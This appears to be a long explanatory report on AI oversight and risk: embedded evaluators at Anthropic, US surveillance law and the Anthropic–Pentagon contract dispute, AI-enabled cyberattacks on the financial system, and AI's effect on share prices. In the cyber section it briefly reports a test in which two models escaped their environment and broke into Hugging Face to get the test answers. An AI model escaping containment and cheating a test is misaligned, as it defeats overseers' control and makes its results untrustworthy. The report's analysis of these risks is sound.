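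Outside assessors are the newest restraint. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff were getting access much like an employee's. The six-person team has company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes but can require it to redact certain sensitive information.

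METR's first results show how much that exception matters. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) stated that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, including its disagreement about the early-warning threshold, and say where the redactions mattered, but readers can't check much of its reasoning.

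Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside testing of its models before release, and it says the testers use their own methods. But OpenAI's lawyers and press team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

Funding from developers complicates the independence of some assessors. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it access and free use of their models. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm that will also place evaluators inside Anthropic. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better and that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the firm they evaluate. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that no standards yet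 exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, its people have close social ties to AI companies (which METR acknowledges), and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks can't remove their supervisors.

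Gyges is right about authority, but he underestimates the effect of publicity. If Anthropic expelled METR after a critical report, customers and legislators would notice, which gives Anthropic a reason not to do it. The larger gap is in the assessors' remit. Amodei's commitment covers safety practices, incidents, and whether models and their training are sound. An assessor with that remit might find a hidden loyalty in a model. But the commitment does not mention who reads users' conversations or whom the security team tracks, and a developer could commit abuses in both areas with the models it has today.

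## May a government use AI to analyse data on its own people?

In the United States, the government may mostly use AI to analyse data on its own people if it obtained the data lawfully. American law regulates how agencies collect information far more closely than what software they use to read it. This gap mattered less when agencies had too few analysts to read the data they held. The gap led to a public dispute in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. The department maintained that such surveillance was already illegal, and blacklisted the company.

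### Buying data instead of demanding it

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. The government needs a warrant for many searches, and a judge grants one only if there is probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. Courts long held that this protection did not cover records a person had given to someone else, such as a bank or a phone company, so the police could demand a list of someone's calls without a warrant.

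The Supreme Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), where investigators had traced a robbery suspect's movements through his phone company's records. The Court held that even seven days of these records reveal so much that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand them over. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it applied the same reasoning to shorter periods, because even a brief location history can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a political rally.

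In both cases the government had compelled a company to produce records. Agencies do not think the warrant requirement applies when a company sells the records willingly, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. For example, an agency that wants to know whose phones were at a rally needs a warrant to demand the locations from Google. But if a data broker has gathered the same locations from a weather app, the agency can buy them as an advertiser could, without a warrant.

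This has some logic, since it would be odd if a newspaper or a foreign government could buy a dataset that the FBI could not. But the rulings in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* depended on how much location records reveal, and they reveal just as much when an agency pays for them. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) reports that no independent court had ruled on the purchases by March 2026 and that the executive branch had never published its legal reasoning. People rarely learn that an agency has bought their data, so few can sue.

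The Pentagon admits buying commercially available information but has not revealed how much. Press reports collected by Just Security suggest that it buys a great deal. US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day and sometimes includes browsing histories and the contents of messages. Under a 2024 policy, intelligence agencies must take more care with "sensitive" commercial data, but each agency decides what is sensitive, and the policy does not name location data.

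Older software could combine such purchases by linking records that shared a name or phone number. A language model can link records without a shared identifier, as the re-identification experiments showed.

### Messages collected as foreign intelligence

The government also holds messages that Americans exchanged with foreigners it was spying on, many of them collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). A special court approves the government's procedures for up to a year. The National Security Agency (NSA) then chooses foreign targets outside the United States without court approval for each one, and American phone, email and cloud companies must hand over the targets' communications. The FBI and other agencies can search these communications for information about a particular American without a warrant.

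Section 702 surveillance had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The NSA has refused to estimate how many Americans' messages it collects along with the targets'. If each target wrote to just one American, and no two to the same one, that would be about 350,000 Americans.

Supporters argue that the searches are now under control. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* points out that since 2024 FBI agents have needed a supervisor's approval before most searches for Americans, and that political appointees cannot give it. The FBI's count of such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Critics reply that the FBI broke earlier rules. The FISA court once called its violations "persistent and widespread", and they included searches for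 people arrested at protests and for political donors.

Executive Order 12333, a presidential order from 1981, allows much broader collection abroad with no court involved. Section 702 requires a particular target, but under the order an agency can sometimes record everything that passes through a cable or a country's phone system. One NSA programme recorded nearly every mobile call made in the Bahamas and stored the recordings for 30 days, including those of Americans who phoned the islands.

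To protect Americans in these collections, agencies must normally delete unreviewed messages after five years, hide Americans' names in reports, and follow special procedures when they search for Americans. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* argues that language models weaken all three protections. A model could write justifications for keeping millions of messages, far more than an official could seriously check before signing. It could also work out a hidden name from the rest of a report, even though analysts are supposed to file a request for such names.

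The argument about searches is the most convincing. The special procedures apply when an analyst types in an American's name, email address or phone number. An analyst who asks a model to identify the organisers of a protest types none of these, but the model may read thousands of Americans' messages to find the answer. The published number of searches could therefore fall while agencies read more messages. The public does not know whether any agency works this way, because whatever the FISA court has written about AI remains classified.

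### Section 702 has lapsed, but collection continues

Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June 2026. Members had long disagreed about whether to require warrants, and Democratic support collapsed after President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a loyalist housing official, to run national intelligence temporarily. Some Republicans were also uneasy. McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR that Senate Republican leader John Thune said the country did not need a "weaponized" intelligence director.

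The expiry has changed little so far. In March, the FISA court reportedly approved a year of collection, and existing approvals stay in force until they run out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that they will run out on 17 March 2027. After that, agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Many targets would not meet that standard. If each application took ten hours, applying for orders on all the 2025 targets would take about 2,000 full-time staff a year.

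The government therefore wants the law back soon. Officials say that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, and that delay puts lives at risk. Supporters want to renew it before January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. One plan is to attach it to the annual defence bill (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, favours early renewal and predicts "a very different 702" if Congress waits.

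Senator Ron Wyden, who wants a warrant requirement, said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). In a letter to Congress, Demand Progress and 26 other groups opposed using the defence bill to renew Section 702 (Demand Progress, 2026, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*). As of mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to include Section 702 in the bill.

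### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. American defence and intelligence agencies were already using Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's terms for these agencies were looser than its public ones and allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

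The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public record of what followed. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

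Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The Pentagon was thus threatening to treat Claude as either too dangerous to use or too important to do without.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the official whose memorandum had justified the designation, emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

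They did not reach a deal. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use".

### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The law at issue in that case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. The government's evidence was mainly a four-page memorandum, and neither side disputed that Anthropic could not change or switch off a model once it was deployed. The court added that the Pentagon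 was free to choose another supplier.

The government had already retreated from part of Hegseth's announcement. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September. That law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as the buyer needs. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic may have no kill switch, but it shapes Claude's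 behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. The court also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic over a contract term, not over the company's opinions on AI policy.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" required deception, while Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The ruling matters for surveillance mainly because it makes refusal riskier for every AI company that sells to the government. Neither court had to decide whether the surveillance Anthropic feared would be legal.

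On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

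### Should a supplier set the limits?

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued that no contract term was needed because law and Pentagon policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. The government also argues that it should decide how the military uses AI, because voters can remove a president who misuses the military but not the head of Anthropic. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a vendor that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk in wartime even if it means no harm. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its bans. A commander could hardly accept that during an attack, though the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

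Anthropic accepts that the military makes military decisions, but argues that surveillance law was written before software could read everything an agency holds. An agency may lawfully buy records of people's movements, browsing and associations. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* quotes a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a powerful model could assemble these records into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale". He wrote that if such surveillance is legal, that is only because the law has not caught up with AI. Anthropic also told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

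If the law already banned everything Anthropic was worried about, the Pentagon would have given up little by agreeing to its term. The Pentagon might still have refused on principle, to keep a company from interpreting its orders. But Scott (2026), in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, cites a New York Times report that the Pentagon specifically wanted to analyse bulk commercial data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing. If that report is right, the two sides disagreed about a use the Pentagon actually wanted.

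Anthropic's position also has a practical weakness, because the company cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude and has no technical means of enforcing its terms there. The monitoring that exposed the Malian consultant would therefore not expose misuse by a general. A contractual ban would have worked only if officials obeyed it or an insider reported a breach.

Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios that neither the Pentagon nor a company should be writing these rules. He seems right, since both are doing Congress's job. Until Congress acts, though, a supplier's refusal is one of the few checks that do not depend on the executive branch restraining itself.

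### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal at the end of February, as Anthropic's collapsed. OpenAI said its contract banned mass domestic surveillance and gave better guarantees than Anthropic's original contract. The first published wording mostly required the Pentagon to obey existing law, including Executive Order 12333. It also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.

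On 2 March, after criticism, OpenAI published additional terms stating that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons". The terms also bar "deliberate" tracking or monitoring of Americans, including through the purchase or use of commercial data. The contract does not cover military intelligence agencies such as the NSA.

Laperruque welcomes parts of this but doubts that it closes the gap. Agencies usually describe the Americans in their bulk data as incidental, so they could argue that any surveillance of Americans was unintentional. If only 1% of the prayer app's 98 million users were American, the military would have bought the locations of nearly a million Americans without targeting any of them. The government has also long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching data it already holds. And an intelligence agency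 barred from using the system might ask another part of the Pentagon to run a task for it.

The March terms are still stronger than the first version, because they name commercial data and cover its use as well as its purchase. Their weakness is that the Pentagon will usually decide, in secret and on classified networks, what counts as deliberate.

### What counts as mass surveillance?

Suppose the army sends troops to an American city, buys the location records of every phone there, and uses an AI model to list everyone who attended two or more protests. This is mass surveillance in the ordinary sense, since it covers a whole city, but it may not be surveillance under the government's definition, because the army bought the data and then only searched it. Anthropic meant the ban it wanted to cover cases like this. OpenAI's March terms probably forbid it too, since it would be hard to describe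 making such a list as accidental.

The claim that mass domestic surveillance is already illegal is true only if the term means forcing companies to hand over everyone's records or intercepting purely domestic calls in bulk. A government can still legally buy the same records and have a model read them.

Anthropic's definition of mass surveillance seems to have left out some analysis of Americans' messages. Scott cites a New Yorker story suggesting that the company was willing to let Claude analyse Section 702 data, which includes such messages. Critics such as Just Security would count that as mass surveillance too. The strongest objection to their broader definition is that Section 702 collection is not indiscriminate, because it begins with particular foreign targets. That objection is much weaker when a model searches all the collected messages for a political view.

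### What might change the rules

President Trump replaced the Biden administration's rules on AI in national security on 5 June 2026. His National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 requires agencies to respect civil liberties and privacy law but leaves the details to a policy framework due in September. The earlier rules were more specific, but they also relied almost entirely on agencies to police themselves, and Trump could rescind them on his own authority.

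A statute would be harder to undo. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped federal agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The House passed it in 2024, but the Senate never took it up. The privacy group EPIC supports two other bills, the Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act and the Government Surveillance Reform Act. According to Scott, both would restrict warrantless searches for Americans in Section 702 data and purchases from data brokers.

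Such a law would restrict agencies most when they want data on everyone, because no judge could find probable cause against an entire city. It would restrict them less when they use information they already hold or can read freely, such as public posts. It also might not apply to a model that finds Americans without searching for any of them by name, unless Congress wrote the warrant rule to cover what a search returns as well as what the analyst types. Just Security proposes that agencies should at least have to show that their rules on deleting data, hiding names and running searches still work when they use language models.

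### Europe, and everyone else

The European Union regulates some uses of AI regardless of how an agency obtained the data. Its AI Act restricts live face recognition by police in public places. It bans certain kinds of social scoring, building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras, and predicting from a person's profile alone that they will commit a crime. It also bans software that infers political opinions from biometric data such as faces. That ban does not cover a model that infers them from what people write, although European data protection law restricts how police may use such information.

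The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European intelligence service could do much of what Anthropic feared without breaking it. The service must still follow national law and the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that states may intercept communications in bulk only with independent authorisation and supervision. European police face clearer limits on AI than American police, but the difference between European and American intelligence agencies is smaller than the Act's list of bans suggests.

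Nearly all the American protections, existing or proposed, are for Americans. A warrant rule for Section 702 would not cover searches for a German or a Kenyan who uses an American email service. Anthropic's ban and OpenAI's terms cover only surveillance of Americans. *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* (Irion, 2026) argues that this leaves the rest of the world a legitimate target, and calls for a binding treaty on privacy and AI. It suggests that the EU start by demanding the same safeguards for its citizens' data that Americans have. The United States has little reason to agree while its agencies depend so heavily on foreign communications. Until it agrees, people abroad have to rely mainly on encryption that American companies cannot undo, which still leaves records of whom they contacted and when.

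## How could AI-enabled cyberattacks disrupt the financial system?

Hackers who can get into a mail server or an identity registry can sometimes get into a bank too, but the damage is usually limited to that bank. Rodríguez Fernández (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* that thieves used fraudulent payment orders in 2016 to try to steal $951 million from Bangladesh's central bank and got about $81 million. Banks elsewhere kept paying one another. He also cites an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that a financial firm's once-in-a-decade cyber loss could reach $2.2 billion, which is less than the largest American banks earn in a quarter.

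Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one part of the financial system spreads until the whole system stops working. A hacked bank becomes a systemic problem if other banks run the same vulnerable software, if they depend on its payments, if nobody can tell whether its records are accurate, or if depositors panic.

### How the trouble spreads

A July 2026 bulletin from the BIS, a bank that serves central banks, points out that banks and payment systems depend on long chains of commercial and open-source software and outside suppliers. Suppose each of five banks has a 1% chance of a crippling attack in a given year. If the attacks are independent, the chance that all five banks suffer one that year is one in ten billion. If attackers can get in only through a flaw in a program all five use, the chance could be as high as 1%.

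Accidents at shared suppliers have already caused problems at many firms at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted services in many countries. The Financial Stability Board's *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world* describes another case, a Google Cloud failure in London that disrupted card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals at the financial company Revolut, along with services at several other institutions.

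An attacker who changes a bank's records may do more harm than one who switches off its computers. A bank that has only lost its systems can restore them from a backup. If someone has been altering balances undetected for weeks, the backups may be wrong too, and the bank has to compare its records with those of its customers and other banks before it can safely pay anyone. The other banks may also wonder whether the intruder has been in their systems.

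Frightened depositors could spread the disruption further. Banco de España's *Financial Stability Implications of Technological Disruption in Cyber Security* (2026) cites research linking cyberattacks to deposit outflows, sometimes to banks that only seem safer. Withdrawals can be very fast even without a cyberattack, as when customers took $42 billion out of Silicon Valley Bank in one day in March 2023. A hacked bank may be partly protected from such a run because its customers can't get their money out, but they may withdraw money from other banks instead.

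### A bank that can receive but not send

Banks pay each other from accounts they hold at the central bank. In a hypothetical example, a large bank, Alpha, exchanges payments with ten smaller ones. Each smaller bank starts the day with $15 billion in its account, sends Alpha $10 billion and expects $10 billion back.

One morning an attack stops Alpha from sending payments. It still receives them, because the central bank credits its account whether or not Alpha's own computers work. By evening, Alpha has an extra $100 billion that it can't send, and each of the others has $5 billion instead of $15 billion. If each wants to hold at least $8 billion overnight, each is $3 billion short, or $30 billion in all.

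Nobody has lost any money yet, since Alpha still owes what it failed to pay. But the smaller banks have to borrow $30 billion or hold back payments of their own. If they hold back payments, the people and companies expecting that money may be unable to pay their own bills.

If Alpha were still frozen on the second day and the other banks kept paying it, they would run out of cash around midday. They would need to borrow a total of $130 billion to make all their payments and end the day with $8 billion. A quick warning would have prevented most of this. If the smaller banks had stopped paying Alpha halfway through the first day, each would have ended it with $10 billion, though Alpha's customers would have waited longer for their money.

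### The New York Fed's "pre-mortem"

In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) ran the same scenario on real payments. They call it a pre-mortem because they study a disaster before it happens. Their 2018 data cover Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments between banks, which carried about $2.8 trillion a day. The five most active banks sent close to half of that amount.

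The researchers took each day's actual payments and deleted every payment that one of those five banks had sent. They then recalculated every other bank's end-of-day cash balance. They counted a bank as impaired if its balance fell far enough below its usual level.

On average, the attack impaired only 6% of the other institutions, but those impaired included some very large ones and held 38% of bank assets, excluding the attacked bank's. In the journal version, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022) put the main estimate at 31% of the network. The following figures come from the earlier version.

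The total shortfall grew from $122 billion on the first day of the outage to about $1 trillion by the fifth. Attacking a supplier could also do more damage than attacking a bank. When the researchers disabled all the clients of one provider that served several large and medium-sized banks, an average of 60% of banks by assets became impaired. Attacks on small banks could also affect large ones. On 9% of days, attacks on some group of domestic banks with under $10 billion in assets each would have impaired at least one of the largest institutions.

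These are estimates of the damage from a successful attack, and the study includes no estimate of how likely one is. The main scenario also assumes that nobody reacts. A central bank would probably lend to the banks that ran short of cash, which would reduce the damage. But banks might make it worse by hoarding cash, and the payments they held back could then exceed two and a half times America's daily GDP.

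*When It Rains, It Pours* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2025) reports that other researchers found the model's main dynamics in an actual attack on an American financial service provider. This suggests that the model is right about how disruption spreads, even if its percentages are rough.

### How authorities reacted to Mythos

Within 24 hours of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell convened the heads of Bank of America, Citi, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. A week later, Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey warned that the model could "crack the whole cyber risk world open".

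Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally. Rodríguez Fernández cites a Financial Times report of 18 May that Anthropic had agreed, at Bailey's request, to brief the FSB on weaknesses Mythos had found in the financial system. Three days earlier, the Bank of England, the British Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority had jointly warned that the hacking skills of current models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Bank of England, FCA and Treasury Raise Alarm Over Frontier AI*.

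The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (May 2026) warned that attackers with highly capable AI models could find weaknesses in widely used systems and exploit them at many institutions before anyone could repair them. The IMF thought the risk was limited because few people had the models and because banks use closed, specialised software, which is harder to attack than open-source code. It expected both protections to erode quickly. The first has already eroded, since anyone can now download Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

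Banco de España, Spain's central bank, was calmer, finding "no evidence of an immediate systemic threat" in its spring report and warning against alarmist interpretations. The report noted that most of what was known about Mythos came from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in it. The AI Security Institute has since confirmed much of what the models can do, which weakens that doubt. But the report's other argument still holds. To cause a systemic run on deposits, attackers would have to carry out severe, prolonged attacks on several banks, or on suppliers that many banks use, at the same time.

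Later statements are mostly consistent with the IMF's view of where the danger lies. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a June IMF note, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) are less worried about new kinds of attack than about how far and fast existing kinds could spread. In *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), the ESRB, the European Union's systemic-risk watchdog, treats Mythos as one example of a class of models and acknowledges that there is little data on their real-world use.

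On 31 August, Bailey wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors that cyber risk was the most immediate concern about frontier AI (Financial Stability Board, 2026). He advised preparing for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (Martin, 2026). He also warned that high prices, optimism about AI and borrowing to buy shares could amplify a fall in the markets.

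### Does AI add a new weakness?

As of early December 2026, no AI-enabled attack is publicly known to have caused a systemic event. In January 2025, Eisenbach and colleagues wrote that no cyberattack of any kind had caused one.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Jon Danielsson (2026), an economist at the London School of Economics, criticizes much of the discussion for starting with triggers, such as cheaper hacking, and argues that "a list of triggers is not a systemic-risk analysis". Whether cheaper hacking leads to a crisis depends on a few basic vulnerabilities in the financial system and on the state of the system when the attack comes. The dangerous case is what he calls a "double coincidence", in which an attack lands while markets are already under stress. A missing payment looks like a computer problem on a calm day, but in a crisis other banks may take it as a sign that the sender is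 insolvent.

*When It Rains, It Pours* estimates from payments data that a cyberattack on one of the five largest banks in late February and early March 2020, as the pandemic hit markets, would have done about 50% more damage than one at other times that year.

AI can make this coincidence more likely just by increasing the number of attacks. Suppose markets are under severe stress on one day in a hundred. The chance that at least one serious attack falls on such a day rises from about 10% with ten attacks at random times to 63% with a hundred. An attacker who can wait can choose a day when markets are stressed, because stress is easy to see in market prices. Danielsson adds that a state could create the stress first, for example with a fake video reporting that a bank is failing.

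Rodríguez Fernández argues instead that frontier AI has turned cyber risk from a problem for individual firms into one that can strike many at once. This is partly right, since attacking fifty banks used to take many skilled people. But AI makes it easier to exploit a weakness that already existed. Banks already shared software, and in 2017 WannaCry spread through many organisations at once.

The better candidates for something new lie elsewhere. Banks increasingly depend on AI companies themselves: the top three outside providers supplied 44% of the third-party AI models in British financial firms in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. An attack on one of these providers could therefore reach many banks. (Danielsson's other concerns include banks using similar models to manage their money, which is a danger even without an attack.)

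AI models may also carry out attacks on their own. Danielsson describes an OpenAI test in July 2026 in which two models found a previously unknown flaw, escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. He calls it the first known case of AI carrying out a real attack without a human directing it. If such a model froze a large bank's payments, the trigger would be new, but the cash shortage would spread in the usual way.

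### When the repair causes the outage

Banks can also cause outages by rushing to install patches. Every patch changes working software and may break something. If a bank installs 1,000 patches a year and one in a thousand causes an outage, it should expect one outage a year. If AI finds so many flaws that the bank installs 5,000 patches a year, and less testing doubles the failure rate, it should expect ten outages a year.

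In November 2026, many people suspected that AI-enabled cyberattacks had started to disrupt the financial system. *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* (McMillan, 2026) reports that Microsoft 365 users lost their email on Thursday 12 November and that air travel stopped across the United States on Friday. Chase's banking services had problems the following Monday, and on Tuesday the National Security Agency's internal network crashed and Apple had an outage.

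Officials denied that hackers were responsible. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that these were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes". The evidence that hurried security patches caused them varies from case to case:

| Outage | Stated cause | Was it hurried patching? |
|---|---|---|
| Air travel | New fibre-optic cables flooded an old network with data | Probably not |
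| Microsoft 365 | Microsoft said AI was not the cause | No public evidence |
| Chase | A "software bug" | Possible |
| Apple | An "internal update" | Possible |
| National Security Agency | Clayton blamed the rush to patch | Probably |

The Microsoft and NSA explanations come from *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). The others come from *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (ABC News, 2026). *Inside the secret briefings* (Ibbetson, 2026) reports that bank executives and NSA officials privately told lawmakers that a rush to fix flaws found by AI had caused the outages. This would establish the cause of Chase's outage if it were reliable, but it comes from anonymous sources who spoke to another news outlet. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told ABC News that "no one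 has fully explained anything".

The Chase outage, which the bank called a bug, is the most relevant one here because it also caused online delays at several other large American banks. The disruption was far from systemic.

### Which defences would help?

Recovery tests look like the best investment because shorter outages do much less damage. In the New York Fed's model, restoring payments after one day instead of five would avoid nearly 90% of the cash shortfall. A useful test would have a bank rebuild its accounts on clean machines when it can't trust its own records. Banco de España says the specialists who stage mock attacks on banks should be able to imitate attackers using models like Mythos.

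Banks have too little reason to pay for fast recovery. A bank that recovers slowly bears its own losses but not those of the banks waiting for its payments. Adrian and colleagues cite weak private incentives as one reason for governments to get involved. Supervisors could set a maximum recovery time and make each large bank prove it can meet that limit.

Shared patching schedules would help prevent banks from all installing a faulty patch on the same night, which may cause them to fail together. A few banks could install each patch first, while the banks that handle their payments in an emergency wait a day. That delay could be expensive if criminals are already using the flaw the patch fixes, so the schedule should let banks install emergency patches immediately. The schedule would also need protection, since an attacker could use it to see which banks were still exposed.

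Fallback payment routes are appealing but hard to build. Some private payment systems reduce the cash banks need by offsetting payments. If two banks owe each other $10 billion and $9 billion, only $1 billion has to move. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that if such systems failed and everything went through Fedwire, banks would have to process extra payments worth about three times their daily reserves. Banks without enough cash couldn't use the fallback, so the central bank would have to be ready to lend. The fallback also can't depend on the same software or supplier as the system it replaces.

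Central banks normally respond to a cash shortage by lending, which could have solved the smaller banks' problem in the Alpha example. But Danielsson points out that an attack on the payment system could stop the central bank's money from reaching the banks that need it. Lending also can't establish whether a bank's records are accurate. To do that, the authorities might have to close banks for a few days and publicly confirm which ones the attack had not affected.

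Banks have also asked for access to the restricted models. JPMorgan Chase got Mythos Preview at its launch, while most banks had to wait. Banco de España called for firms outside the United States to have access to Project Glasswing or something similar. That seems right, because problems at a poorly protected European or African bank can spread to an American one. Access would help banks most with software they wrote themselves, which nobody else will check.

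More access would also mean more flaws to repair. Arun Sundararajan, also at New York University, told ABC News that detection had improved dramatically but that correction had not sped up as much. A bank with a backlog of untested patches might be safer hiring people to test them than buying a model to find more flaws.

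## Why do share prices swing when AI capabilities advance?

Share prices can fall a long way without anyone attacking a bank or breaking a rule, because investors pay for what they expect a company to earn in the future. A simple formula shows how much a change in those expectations can matter:

price = cash flow / (discount rate − growth rate)

Cash flow is the money investors expect the company to produce for its owners next year. The discount rate is the yearly return they demand for holding the share, and the growth rate is how fast they expect cash flow to grow each year, forever. No real company grows that steadily, but the formula is good enough to explain why prices jump.

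Suppose the discount rate is 9% and investors expect growth of 5%. The price is then 1 / (0.09 − 0.05), or 25 times next year's cash flow. If the release of a new AI model leads them to expect growth of only 3%, the price drops to 1 / (0.09 − 0.03), or 16.7 times. The share loses a third of its value even though no customers have left yet. Prices are this sensitive because about 69% of the original price pays for cash that the company will produce more than ten years from now.

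Share prices can fall even when investors aren't convinced that growth will slow. If investors who expected 5% growth come to see a one-in-four chance of 3% instead, the price falls by about 8%. A small change of opinion about the 2040s can therefore wipe out billions of dollars in market value, and nobody can check until then whether the new opinion is right.

### Companies that AI might replace

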